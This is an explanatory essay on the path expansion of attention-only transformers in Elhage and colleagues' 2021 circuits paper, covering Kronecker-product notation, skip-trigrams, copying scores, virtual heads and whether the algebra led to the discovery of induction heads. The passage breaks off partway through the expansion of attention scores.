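# Path expansion of attention-only transformers and whether tensor-product notation led to the discovery of induction heads

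## Attention-only transformers, the Kronecker product and induction heads

Transformers are the neural networks behind most current language models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic rewrote some very small transformers as sums of simple terms, using the linear algebra symbol ⊗. They also reported "induction heads", components that continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. Did the rewriting lead them to induction heads, or did it mainly organize what they already suspected from plots of the models' attention and a bump in the training loss?

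The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a trained network's weights what computation the network performs.

### Tokens, the residual stream and one attention head

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 of them in this case). The embedding matrix W_E turns each token into a vector. At the end of the model, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the vector at each position into a list of scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities for the next token.

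The layers sit between the two ends. Every position in the text has its own vector, and each layer adds its output to that vector. The running sum is called the residual stream. Nelson Elhage, on his blog Made of Bugs, calls it a "state vector" that each layer updates. In the small models of the 2021 paper, each vector typically has 768 entries, and a text can be up to 2,048 tokens long. The stream itself only adds, so one can always split the sum back into its terms.

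Attention layers move information from one position to another. Each layer has several attention heads, typically 12 in these models. In the following description of a single head, x_i is the residual stream vector at position i.

1. It multiplies x_i by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get three shorter vectors (64 entries each): a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i.
2. The attention score of position i for position j is the dot product of q_i and k_j. A mask rules out every j later than i, since a model that has to predict the next token must not have access to it.
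3. Softmax turns the scores in each row into weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2 and 1, for instance, become weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The weights A_ij make up the attention pattern A.
4. The head averages the values with these weights, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, W_O, to bring it back to full size, and adds it to the residual stream at position i.

Queries, keys and values are convenient for computation, but a head can be described without them. The score in step 2 equals x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j, so W_Q and W_K matter only through their product, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. In the same way, W_O and W_V matter only through W_OV = W_O W_V. For example, doubling every entry of W_V and halving every entry of W_O leaves the head's output unchanged. So a head has two working parts, W_QK, which sets where it attends, and W_OV, which sets what an attended position contributes.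 Elhage and colleagues note that multiplying these matrices out in a program would be inefficient, because the products are much larger than the factors, but that the fastest form to run need not be the easiest to understand.

The heads of a layer also act independently, though this is hard to see in the usual presentation. The original transformer paper stacks the vectors r_i from all the heads and multiplies the stack by one output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head turns the product into a sum in which each head adds its own W_O r_i.

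### What the 2021 models leave out

An ordinary transformer alternates attention layers with MLP layers, small feed-forward networks that process each position separately and hold about two thirds of the model's parameters. Elhage and colleagues trained models without MLP layers, explaining that attention heads had no counterpart in the earlier work on vision networks that they wanted to extend, and that attention heads can be analyzed especially cleanly in isolation. They had also made much less progress on understanding MLP layers, and they describe this gap as a major weakness. MLP layers are also harder to analyze mathematically, because each has a nonlinear function in its middle (GeLU, a smoothed threshold) and one cannot multiply matrices straight through it.

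Biases and layer normalisation matter less. A bias is a constant added after a matrix multiplication, and appending a 1 to every vector turns it into one more column of the matrix. *Some Structures in Transformer Architectures* (Menon, 2025) gives the enlarged matrix. Before a layer uses a vector, layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Everything except the division is a fixed linear map plus a constant, so the neighbouring weights can absorb it. The division multiplies the vector by a single number that depends on the input. Because that number passes unchanged through the matrix multiplications that follow, it changes the size of each term but not its form. Terms that pass through different normalisations are therefore hard to compare in size.

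The trained models do apply layer normalisation, and only the equations ignore it. The MLP layers, however, are missing from the models themselves, so a result about an attention-only transformer needs separate evidence before it can be applied to an ordinary one. Others have tried to include the missing parts in the analysis. According to *TensorLens* (2026), Kobayashi and colleagues extended the analysis of attention matrices to residual connections and normalisation in 2021, and to the feed-forward layer in 2023.

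These models add information about position only to the inputs used to form queries and keys. Position can therefore influence where a head attends, but the residual stream does not carry it directly.

### The Kronecker product

Collect the vectors x_i in a table x with one row for each position. Multiplying x by a matrix on the left mixes the rows, that is, the positions. Multiplying on the right changes the vector inside each row and leaves positions alone. Attention does both, and ordinary matrix notation has no mark for which is which. *Named Tensor Notation* (2021) makes this complaint about the standard attention formula, softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V: a reader cannot tell from the formula whether the product QKᵀ sums over the positions or over the features. (It sums over the features.)

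The Kronecker product puts the two multiplications into one operator with two labelled slots. For a table x with one row for each position, its action is

(A ⊗ W)x = A x Wᵀ

The left slot acts across positions and the right slot acts on the vector at each position. The transpose is needed only because the vectors are the rows of x. The two most important special cases are Id ⊗ W, where Id is the identity matrix, which applies W at every position without moving anything between positions, and A ⊗ Id, which moves vectors between positions without changing their contents. Menon stores tokens as columns instead, so his rule for P ⊗ Q is QXPᵀ, with the two matrices on opposite sides from the rule above.

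Here is a case with two positions and vectors of length two.

```
A = | 1    0   |     W = | 0  1 |     x = | 1  2 |
    | 0.5  0.5 |         | 3  0 |         | 5  4 |
```

The first position attends only to itself, and the second divides its attention equally between the two positions. W maps (a, b) to (b, 3a). Applying W to each row of x first turns (1, 2) into (2, 3) and (5, 4) into (4, 15). Mixing the rows with A then leaves the first row as (2, 3) and replaces the second with the average of (2, 3) and (4, 15), which is (3, 9).

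```
(A ⊗ W)x = A x Wᵀ = | 2  3 |
                    | 3  9 |
```

Mixing first and applying W afterwards gives the same answer. The average of (1, 2) and (5, 4) is (3, 3), and W maps that to (3, 9).

Textbooks usually define A ⊗ W as a block matrix, in which each entry of A becomes that entry times the whole of W:

```
        | 0    1    0    0   |
A ⊗ W = | 3    0    0    0   |
        | 0    0.5  0    0.5 |
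        | 1.5  0    1.5  0   |
```

Writing the rows of x end to end as (1, 2, 5, 4) and multiplying by the block matrix gives (2, 3, 3, 9), the same numbers as before. For a model with 2,048 positions and 768 dimensions, the full block matrix would have about 2.5 trillion entries, so it is useful for reasoning but impractical to build.

The block form also shows how restricted these operators are. A general 4-by-4 matrix has 16 free entries, whereas A and W have only eight between them. An operator of the form A ⊗ W applies the same W at every position and the same mixing A to every feature, so a single head cannot take half of its information from one earlier token and half from another. It can only average the two.

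One rule is enough for the algebra that follows, the mixed-product rule:

(A ⊗ B)(C ⊗ D) = AC ⊗ BD

Under this rule, when two such operators act in succession, the matrices in the left slots multiply together, and so do those in the right slots. This follows from the definition above. C ⊗ D acts first and gives C x Dᵀ; A ⊗ B then gives A C x Dᵀ Bᵀ, which equals (AC) x (BD)ᵀ. Menon proves the same rule from the block matrices.

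### One head as A ⊗ W_OV

Steps 1 and 4 of the head now fit in a single expression. Computing the values applies W_V at every position, so it is Id ⊗ W_V. The weighted average mixes positions and is A ⊗ Id. The output matrix again acts at every position, Id ⊗ W_O. With the first operation written on the right, as usual, the output of the head is

h(x) = (Id ⊗ W_O)(A ⊗ Id)(Id ⊗ W_V)x

Apply the mixed-product rule twice. The left slots multiply to Id · A · Id = A, and the right slots to W_O · Id · W_V = W_OV. What remains is

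h(x) = (A ⊗ W_OV)x

or, without the symbol, h(x) = A x W_OVᵀ. In the worked example, A is the attention pattern of a tiny head and W is its W_OV.

The main lesson Elhage and colleagues draw from this form is that the choice of which tokens a head moves information from is separable from the choice of what information it moves and how it writes it. The two choices appear on opposite sides of the ⊗ in the formula.

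The expression is not linear in x, although it looks linear, because A itself depends on x through W_QK and the softmax. The head becomes linear only if one records the attention pattern on a given input and then holds it fixed. Layer normalisation aside, all of the model's nonlinearity is in A, and the formula for the head's output does not show how A is computed. This matters for induction heads in particular because they are distinguished by where they attend.

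### What an induction head does

Suppose each word is one token in the sentence "Ada Kowalczyk rang the bell, and when nobody answered, Ada …". An induction head at the second "Ada" attends to "Kowalczyk", the token after the first "Ada", and raises the probability that "Kowalczyk" comes next. In general, where the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the head predicts "B". If the current token has not occurred before, the heads that Elhage and colleagues examined attend to a special token at the start of the text and contribute nothing.

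The head can work even if the name never appeared in training. In the 2021 paper, induction heads also worked on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help. This makes them a simple mechanism for in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better by using earlier parts of the same text. They appeared only in models with at least two attention layers, because the usual construction needs the output of a head in an earlier layer. Neel Nanda, one of the paper's authors, said on the podcast AXRP that the group had found the circuit in every transformer it had looked at, up to about 13 billion parameters.

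### Notation, algebra and simplification

"The tensor-product framework" can mean three separate things, and an argument about whether it led to induction heads goes nowhere until one says which.

The tensor-product notation is the ⊗ symbol, and everything in this section can be written without it. The output of a head at position i is Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, an ordinary sum equivalent to (A ⊗ W_OV)x. The symbol also carries no information about transformers. The LessWrong post *understanding the tensor product formulation in transformer*, written to understand the 2021 paper, concludes that any product of three matrices ABC can be written as (A ⊗ C) acting on B (strictly, with a transpose on C). If the notation led to the discovery of induction heads, it did so by making something easier to notice, as good notation sometimes does.

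The algebra expands a whole model into a sum with one term for each route through it. Each attention layer passes its input along and adds the output of its heads, so two layers in a row behave like (1 + a)(1 + b), which multiplies out to 1 + a + b + ab. The expansion relies on the residual stream and the distributive law, and it works in any notation that keeps positions and features separate. Elhage and colleagues write that most of their mathematical observations were not new, and describe their contribution as using them for interpretability.

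Studying models with one or two layers and no MLPs makes both the algebra and the attention plots easier to use. The path expansion can't continue through an MLP's nonlinearity, so removing the MLPs simplifies the algebra. The plots are easier to use because a model with two layers of 12 heads has only 24 attention patterns for a given text, few enough to inspect one by one. The discovery of induction heads in such a model is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the algebra rather than the plots led to it.

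## How expanding a one-layer model yields skip-trigrams

### A model with no layers

The smallest possible transformer has no attention layers. It embeds each token and immediately unembeds it, so its logits come from one matrix, W_U W_E, which has a column for each present token and a row for each possible next token. Each token enters the model as a one-hot vector, with about 50,000 zeros and a single 1 that marks the token. Multiplying W_U W_E by this vector selects the token's column, which holds the logits for the next token.

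Such a model makes the same prediction after every "in", whatever came before it. At best, it learns bigram statistics, meaning how often each token directly follows each other token. The ideal column contains the logarithms of those frequencies, because softmax exponentiates them back into probabilities. The model can only approximate this ideal, because the vectors between embedding and unembedding have 768 entries. W_U W_E therefore has rank 768 at most, so all 50,000 columns are mixtures of 768 basic ones. Elhage and colleagues compare this to Levy and Goldberg's 2014 argument that many word-embedding methods factor a similar table of log-likelihoods.

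### From a product to a sum

A one-layer model puts an attention layer between embedding every token and unembedding every position. Its input is t, a table of one-hot vectors with one row for each position. The model's output is the product of these three operations applied to t, with the earliest on the right. The attention layer adds its heads' outputs to its input, so its factor is the identity, Id ⊗ Id, plus a term A^h ⊗ W_OV^h for each head h.

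```
T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id ⊗ Id + Σ A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

  = (Id ⊗ W_U)(Id ⊗ Id)(Id ⊗ W_E)
      + Σ (Id ⊗ W_U)(A^h ⊗ W_OV^h)(Id ⊗ W_E)

  = Id ⊗ W_U W_E  +  Σ A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)
```

The second line follows from the distributive law alone, and the third from applying the mixed-product rule to each term. In the term for head h, the left factors multiply to Id · A^h · Id = A^h, and the right factors multiply to W_U W_OV^h W_E.

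In the first line each factor is a layer. In the last line each term is a complete route from an input token to the logits, and a model with 12 heads has 13 of them. Without the ⊗, the logits at position i are

logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j

The term Id ⊗ W_U W_E is the direct path, which is the same as the zero-layer model and so can affect only bigram statistics. It does not have to contain the whole bigram table, because the heads now predict part of it. Elhage and colleagues found that in larger models the direct path often seems to cover word pairs that general grammatical rules would not produce, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

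Training may not teach a model everything its direct path can represent. *Attention with Markov* examines transformers trained on sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before, so a bigram table would be a perfect solution. Single-layer models could learn this table, but they often got stuck at a solution that reflects only how common each symbol is overall.

The head terms bring in earlier tokens. At position i, each head adds an average of columns of W_U W_OV^h W_E, one for each attended token, weighted by the attention pattern. The logits are the sum of all the terms. Adding to a logit multiplies the odds, so adding 2.4 to one token's logit makes that token e^2.4, or about 11, times more likely relative to every token whose logit stays the same.

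### Freezing the attention patterns

As with a single head, the sum is linear in the tokens only if the attention patterns are held fixed. Elhage and colleagues fix them by imagining two runs on the same text, the first to record every head's pattern and the second to reuse those patterns. One can then calculate exactly how much each earlier token contributed to each logit through each head, up to the rescaling by the final layer normalisation.

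This accounting holds only for the text used to record the patterns. If we replace an earlier "keep" with "hold", the frozen model still attends to that position as strongly as before, while the real model may attend elsewhere. So freezing justifies studying what a head does with a token separately from why it attends to that token, but a full explanation needs both.

### Two tables over pairs of tokens

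In a one-layer model the attention pattern also comes down to token pairs. Every vector entering the layer is the embedding of a token, so the attention score between two positions is

score_ij = t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E) t_j

Since t_i and t_j are one-hot, this product is one entry of the matrix in brackets. Each head therefore has two tables, each about 50,000 by 50,000.

The QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E, has a row for each possible present token and a column for each possible earlier token. Its entries are attention scores before softmax. The OV circuit, W_U W_OV^h W_E, has a column for each possible earlier token and a row for each possible next token. Its entries are how much the head would add to each next token's logit if it attended only to the earlier token.

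The expansion still works with layer normalisation, because each token's embedding can be normalised in advance in the first layer, as Elhage and colleagues did for their tables. Position is a bigger omission, since a table over pairs of tokens doesn't include it. Usually a few heads in a one-layer model attend mainly by relative position, and one of their examples attends to either the present token or the one before it. Such heads are possible because the position vectors consist of sine waves. Moving along by one position rotates these vectors by a fixed angle, so W_QK can apply the matching rotation to make a head attend to tokens at a particular distance.

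### Reading skip-trigrams from the tables

The QK circuit links an earlier token A to the current token B, and the OV circuit links A to a possible next token C. Elhage and colleagues call the resulting pattern, "A … B C", a skip-trigram. They borrowed the name from the skip-grams of earlier word-embedding research.

We can read skip-trigrams from the weights by choosing a head and a source token A. The largest entries in A's column of the QK circuit give the present tokens from which the head attends most to A, and the largest entries in A's column of the OV circuit give the next tokens that A promotes. *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies* applies this method to one row from the 2021 paper, where the source is "perfect". The present tokens that attend to it are "are", "looks", "is" and "provides", and the tokens it promotes are "perfect" itself and, less strongly, "super", "absolute"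 and "pure". So when "perfect" appears earlier in a text, the head makes the model more likely to predict it again after "looks".

The published lists show only some of the 50,000 possible sources. According to Schoeninger's (2023) notes for a reading group, the sources were ranked by the product of their largest QK entry, their largest OV entry, and their frequency raised to the power 0.1. Because the exponent is small, rarity has little effect on the score. If two tokens have the same largest QK and OV entries but one is a thousand times rarer, it still scores about half as high as the other. Here are some of the skip-trigrams from the paper.

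| Earlier token (A) | Present token (B) | Promoted next token (C) | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| `keep` | `in` | `mind` | English phrase |
| `Back` | `and` | `forth` | English phrase |
| `Israel` | `K` | `nes` | the Knesset, Israel's parliament |
| `open` | `,` | `rb`, `wb`, `r`, `w` | file modes in Python |
| `<tbody>` | `<` | `td` | table cells in HTML |
| new line, two tabs | new line, one tab | `else`, `elif`, `except` | a Python block that has just ended |

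Several of these depend on how the tokenizer splits text. The last row works only because a line break and the tabs after it form a single token, which therefore encodes the indentation.

Copying takes up most of the heads' capacity. A copying head's OV circuit raises the logit of whichever token the head attends to, and its QK circuit directs attention towards tokens that could plausibly come next. The head has no access to what came before the token's earlier occurrence, so it can copy the token in the wrong place. *Differences in Copying Patterns* illustrates this with a sentence about a panting dog that ends "it was a hot …". A head that attends from "hot" to "dog" pushes the model towards predicting "dog", when the right word is "day". The direct path and the other heads may prevent the mistake.

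Elhage and colleagues remark that a one-layer model can imitate an induction head in a very special case of copying. The tokenizer has a single token for "Ralph" with a space in front, but without the space it splits the name into "R" and "alph". Some heads at "R" attend back to the whole name and predict "alph". This works because the whole name is one token, so the match between "R" and "Ralph" and the continuation "alph" both fit into tables over pairs of tokens, which an arbitrary repeated sequence does not.

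### Why "keep in mind" also promotes "keep in bay"

A skip-trigram involves three tokens, but each table covers only two. If f(A, B, C) is the strength of a skip-trigram, one head can produce only strengths of the form

f(A, B, C) = f₁(A, B) · f₂(A, C)

where f₁ is the attention weight and f₂ is the OV entry. Nothing in the formula depends on B and C together. Elhage and colleagues show what goes wrong with the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay".

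As an example with invented numbers, suppose that "in" and "at" both attend to an earlier "keep" with weight 0.8, and that the OV circuit adds 3 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay" when the head attends fully to "keep". The head then adds 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to each logit, whether the current token is "in" or "at".

| Present token | Gain for "mind" | Gain for "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | 2.4 | 2.4 |
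| "at" | 2.4 | 2.4 |

All four continuations gain the same amount, including "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Lowering the OV entry for "bay" would weaken "at bay" as much as "in bay". "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" calls this a bug and says such bugs often appear in the expanded weights, but it describes the trade as probably a good one for the model overall.

The direct path can repair some of the damage because it depends on B and C together. It can subtract 2.4 from the logit of "bay" after "in" to cancel the gain. But it has no information about "keep", so it makes the same subtraction in every text, and where "keep" never occurred, the odds of "bay" after "in" fall to about an eleventh of what they were. This does little harm if "bay" hardly ever follows "in" anyway. A second head would solve the problem completely. One head could attend to "keep" only from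 "in" and promote "mind", while the other attends to it only from "at" and promotes "bay". This would use up one more of the model's 12 heads. Elhage and colleagues did not measure how much these bugs add to the model's loss.

*A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) attributes the bug to attention working with pairs of tokens and proposes a form of attention with terms for three tokens at once. An MLP after the attention layer can also supply the missing interaction. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) studies small models with a bilinear MLP, which multiplies together two linear functions of its input. Such an MLP can combine A, arriving through attention, with B, arriving on the direct path. For skip-trigrams that end in a quotation mark, 99 of the 100 largest weights for one head fitted a single pattern, in which a verb such as "say", "shout"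 or "whisper" is followed by a comma or colon. So one can still read skip-trigrams from the weights of a model that has an MLP, at least if the MLP is bilinear, which makes it unusually easy to analyze.

### What the tables leave out

The output depends on attention weights, which softmax computes from the QK scores of all the earlier tokens. The gain for "mind" can therefore change even when the entries for "keep", "in" and "mind" stay the same. In the head that gives "keep" a weight of 0.8, a second "keep" raises the combined weight of the two copies to only 0.89, and the gain for "mind" from 2.4 to 2.7. If "keep" occurs once but the text also contains a token whose score is 3 higher, the weight on "keep" falls to about 0.05 and the gain to 0.14.

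Because of this competition, a one-layer model can do things that no sum of fixed skip-trigrams can. One example is predicting the last word of four-word texts in which the first word is "red" or "blue", the second is "up" or "down", and the third is always "so". The fourth should be "yes" after "red up" and "blue down", and "no" after "red down" and "blue up".

With fixed skip-trigrams, each word gives a fixed push towards "yes" (a negative push favours "no"), and the direct path from "so" gives another. The total must be positive for "red up" and "blue down", and negative for "red down" and "blue up". But adding the two totals in either pair gives the same sum, which is the pushes of all four words plus twice the push from the direct path. That sum can't be both positive and negative, so no choice of pushes works for all four cases.

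Two attention heads are enough to solve the task. At "so", one head scores "blue" at 20, "up" and "down" at 10, and everything else at 0. If "blue" is present, it gets nearly all the attention, and its OV column is empty, so the head adds nothing. Otherwise, the head attends to the second word and promotes "yes" for "up" and "no" for "down". The other head works the same way with "red" in place of "blue", but promotes "no" for "up" and "yes" for "down". Someone reading only the OV tables would find "up" promoting "yes" in one head and "no" in the other, and might conclude that the two heads cancel out.

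Elhage and colleagues describe one-layer attention-only models as an ensemble of a bigram model and several skip-trigram models, though they mention in a note that the attention weight depends on all the possible source tokens. Their description is accurate for the terms in the sum once the attention weights are known, but too strong if it means that a fixed list of skip-trigrams can replace the model. A commenter on *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* states that one-layer attention models are not sets of skip-trigrams, and suggests that thinking of them this way had led researchers to misread the algorithm in a toy model.

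Softmax also makes the QK entries hard to rank. Adding 5 to every score in one row doesn't change the attention weights for that present token, so a large entry in the row for "in" may affect attention less than a smaller one in the row for "at". Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clearly correct way to put the rows on a common scale. They also note that a head may have a weight of zero for some skip-trigram because another head already handles it, a problem familiar from linear models with correlated inputs.

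### An eigenvalue score for copying

Elhage and colleagues use eigenvalues to measure how much of a head's OV circuit is devoted to copying, since searching for large entries only turns up striking examples. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only rescales, so Mv = λv, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. When M is an OV circuit, v stands for a weighted group of tokens, which might be all plural words or one word in its various capitalizations. A positive λ means that attending to the group raises the group's own logits.

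The eigenvalue score condenses the whole set into one number:

score = Σ λ_i / Σ |λ_i|

It equals 1 if every eigenvalue is positive and −1 if every one is negative. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens.

```
| 2  1 |  eigenvalues 3 and 1,   score 1
| 1  2 |

| 0  1 |  eigenvalues 1 and −1,  score 0
| 1  0 |
```

Each token promotes itself most in the upper matrix and promotes only the other token in the lower one. A random matrix should score close to 0, since it tends to have as many positive as negative eigenvalues, along with many complex ones. The models' OV circuits had roughly this distribution before training.

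In the trained one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads came out as significantly copying, which agreed with manual inspection of the expanded weights. The computation takes little compute because AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so reordering the factors of the OV circuit gives a 64-by-64 matrix in place of one with 50,000 rows.

The score is still not a proof of copying. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, and the diagonal of an OV circuit holds each token's effect on its own logit. A positive total therefore shows that tokens promote themselves on average, and some may do the opposite:

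```
| −1  −3 |  eigenvalues 1 and 2,  score 1
|  2   4 |
```

This matrix gets the highest possible score, yet the first token lowers its own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues warn of such cases, which can arise when the eigenvectors are not at right angles. They also tried looking at the diagonal and counting how often a random token raises its own logit more than any other token's. These measures agreed, but they did not consider any of them a fully reliable definition.

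One difficulty is that copying has no precise definition. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes heads in slightly larger models that carry over some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. It is hard to say whether that counts as copying. The paper still uses the eigenvalue score as a working measure and later applies it to induction heads too.

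### Billions of entries and the meaning of "fully understood"

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, an expanded OV or QK circuit has about 2.5 billion entries. Each head has one of each, so 12 heads and the direct path make 25 tables with more than 60 billion entries in total.

These entries are far from independent, because each head's tables have a rank of only 64 or 128, depending on the model (*[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026)). With rank 64, two thinner matrices with 3.2 million entries each determine the whole OV circuit. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) uses these rank limits to study how many facts an attention layer can store, and finds that the capacity depends more on the rank of the OV side than on that of the QK side. Low rank makes the tables easier to compute with but not easier to read, because the inner dimensions of the thinner matrices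 have no labels. Every row and column corresponds to a token only after the matrices are multiplied together.

Elhage and colleagues say they understand a one-layer model in the way one can understand a giant linear regression by looking at its weights, or a large database by knowing what a query does. In their view there is "no longer any algorithmic mystery", but the tables contain too much for anyone to hold in their head. They hoped that some matrix decomposition would summarize the tables better.

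The database comparison fits the OV circuits well but the QK circuits less well, because a reader can learn little from one QK entry without knowing what else in the text competes for attention. In the "red up" example, the reader can see every entry but still has to work out how the entries interact to understand what the model computes.

Later researchers made similar tables for larger models, replacing tokens with features found by sparse autoencoders (networks that break a residual stream vector into a small number of more interpretable parts). *Attention Feature Tables in Gemma 2 Residual Streams* did this for one attention layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B without running the model. The connections in the tables were often somewhat meaningful, and the OV circuits were generally easier to interpret than the QK circuits.

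### Weights or attention plots

In their 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues describe finding skip-trigrams by multiplying out the QK and OV circuits and searching for the largest entries. Later accounts sometimes get this wrong. *State space models can express n-gram languages* (2023), for example, credits them with observing skip-gram rules by studying attention heatmaps.

An attention heatmap covers only part of a skip-trigram. It can show that "in" attends to "keep", but not that this makes "mind" or "bay" more likely. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) says that one can plot an attention pattern and read it directly, but calls the OV circuit the "opaque half" of a head. Running the model on "keep … in" could reveal that "bay" becomes more likely, but this test alone would not show which head caused the increase or why "at bay" and "in bay" rise together. The factored form f₁(A, B) · f₂(A,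 C) explains both.

For skip-trigrams, the expansion did more than restate what the plots had already suggested. This came from the algebra rather than the ⊗ notation, since *Paying Attention to Facts* writes the same one-layer equation with ordinary matrix products. The one-layer expansion contains no induction head, because none of its 13 terms passes through more than one head.

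## How expanding a two-layer model displays head composition

A head in the second layer of a two-layer model reads the residual stream after the first-layer heads have added their outputs to it, so it can use information that those heads have moved. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. They point out that without it, a two-layer model would just have more heads for implementing skip-trigrams.

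Composition can change what a second-layer head moves, and we can see this in the expansion of the logits. It can also change where the head attends, which induction heads depend on, but we can see this only by expanding the head's attention scores.

### Expanding the logits

The two-layer model is a product with one more factor than the one-layer model. Here h1 stands for a head in the first layer and h2 for a head in the second.

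```
T = (Id ⊗ W_U)
      · (Id ⊗ Id + Σ A^h2 ⊗ W_OV^h2)
      · (Id ⊗ Id + Σ A^h1 ⊗ W_OV^h1)
      · (Id ⊗ W_E)

  = Id ⊗ W_U W_E
      + Σ A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)                       (h in either layer)
      + Σ (A^h2 A^h1) ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1 W_E)      (one head from each layer)
```

A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has one direct path, 24 single-head terms, and 12 × 12 = 144 terms that pass through a head in both layers. That makes 169, or 13 × 13, because at each layer a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip the layer. Elhage and colleagues mention that skipping could be treated as an extra "identity head", with Id as both its attention pattern and its OV matrix, but they keep the residual stream separate because it has different properties from a real head. A model with L layers has (1 + 12)^L paths, which is 2,197 for three layers and about 23 trillion for 12.

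*Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) had derived the same sum earlier that year, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. It counts C(L, l) · H^l paths through exactly l heads, where H is the number of heads per layer and C(L, l) is the number of ways to choose l layers out of L. Two layers of 12 heads therefore have 1, 24 and 144 paths through zero, one and two heads. Dong and colleagues used the sum to prove that stacked attention layers without skip connections or MLPs quickly make the vectors at all positions identical, and they suggest that skip connections prevent this by preserving short paths. Their argument does not involve induction heads, so the path sum does not lead to them by itself.

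Neel Nanda said on AXRP that nobody could reasonably interpret the full set of paths. In his view, the aim is to pick out things that already have meaning, such as input tokens, attention patterns and logits, and look for the important paths between them.

### Virtual attention heads

Each of the 144 two-head terms has the same form as a single head. Elhage and colleagues call such a term a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns:

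(A^h2 A^h1)_ij = Σ_k A^h2_ik A^h1_kj

For every intermediate position k, the formula multiplies the weight that i gives to k in the second layer by the weight that k gives to j in the first, then adds up the products. Each row of the resulting matrix still sums to 1. Suppose both heads put 0.8 of their attention on the previous token and 0.2 on the current one. The virtual head then puts 0.64 on the token two back, 0.32 on the previous token and 0.04 on the current one.

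Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back. They suggest that virtual heads may already supply any useful information from two tokens back. Virtual heads could also combine more abstract patterns, for instance to attend to the subject of the previous clause.

The virtual head's OV matrix is W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1, or, in full, W_O^h2 (W_V^h2 W_O^h1) W_V^h1. The bracketed 64 by 64 matrix describes how much of the first head's output the second head reads into its values. If it is zero, the virtual head's OV matrix is zero too. This can easily happen, since each head reads from and writes to small subspaces of the 768-dimensional residual stream.

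Heads can also compose through only some of their dimensions. In an exercise on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic published the 2021 paper, the reader builds two previous-token heads with four-dimensional values. The first head copies four dimensions of the previous token. The second copies three more and uses its last dimension to copy something the first head wrote, which therefore comes from two tokens back. Together the heads use seven eighths of their capacity on the previous token and one eighth on the token before it. An ordinary head would have to use its whole attention pattern to copy that small amount of information from two tokens back.

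As layers are added, virtual heads soon outnumber ordinary ones. A 12-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144 ordinary heads but 9,504 pairs of heads from different layers, each of which forms a virtual head. Elhage and colleagues speculate that virtual heads matter more in large models, although these heads contributed little in the two-layer model the paper analyzes.

### Why the logit expansion misses the induction mechanism

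An induction head appears in the logit expansion as one of the 24 single-head terms, A^h2 ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h2 W_E), and does not need any of the 144 terms above. Its term has the same form as the term for a skip-trigram head. It is an induction head because of how the model computes A^h2.

The scores that determine a second-layer head's attention pattern, A^h2, depend on the first-layer heads' outputs. The logit expansion doesn't show this influence, because A^h2 appears in it as a fixed matrix. We also cannot expand A^h2 into a separate term for each contribution to the scores, because softmax makes the effect of each one depend on all the others.

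Freezing the attention patterns therefore leaves out more in a two-layer model than in a one-layer model. Deleting a first-layer head while keeping every recorded pattern fixed removes that head's own term and the 12 virtual heads that start from it from the logits. In the real model, the deletion could also change where every second-layer head attends. If an induction head's attention pattern depends on the deleted head, the frozen calculation leaves out most of the damage.

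Dong and colleagues point out that paths are not fully independent, because all the attention matrices depend on the same input. According to Elhage and colleagues, the second layer's more expressive attention patterns are probably the most radical difference from a one-layer model, and the logit expansion alone does not show them.

### Expanding the attention scores

To see what happens inside A^h2, we need the residual stream at the start of the second layer. At position i it is

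x_i = W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_r A^h_ir W_OV^h W_E t_r

where h runs over the first-layer heads. This sum has 13 parts, namely the token's own embedding and the output of each of the 12 heads. As in any head, score_ij equals x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, with x_i on the query side and x_j on the key side. Since each has 13 parts, multiplying out gives 13 × 13 = 169 terms for every second-layer head. The total matches the logit expansion only because the model has two layers. A path to the logits makes one choice per layer, while a score makes one choice on the query side and another on the key side. In a three-layer model, the logits have 2,197 terms, but the scores of a single third-layer head have 169 × 169 = 28,561.

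Elhage and colleagues write each term with three slots, A_q ⊗ A_k ⊗ W. They need the extra slot because a score has two inputs and the first layer may have moved information into either of them. The contribution of such a term to score_ij is

Σ_r Σ_s (A_q)_ir (A_k)_js W(t_r, t_s)

where W(a, b) is the entry of W for tokens a and b. A_q says which positions the query draws on, A_k says which positions the key draws on, and W scores each pair of tokens found there. The 169 terms fall into four groups.

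```
Id  ⊗ Id  ⊗ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E)                          1 term
A^h ⊗ Id  ⊗ (W_Eᵀ (W_OV^h)ᵀ W_QK W_E)               12 terms
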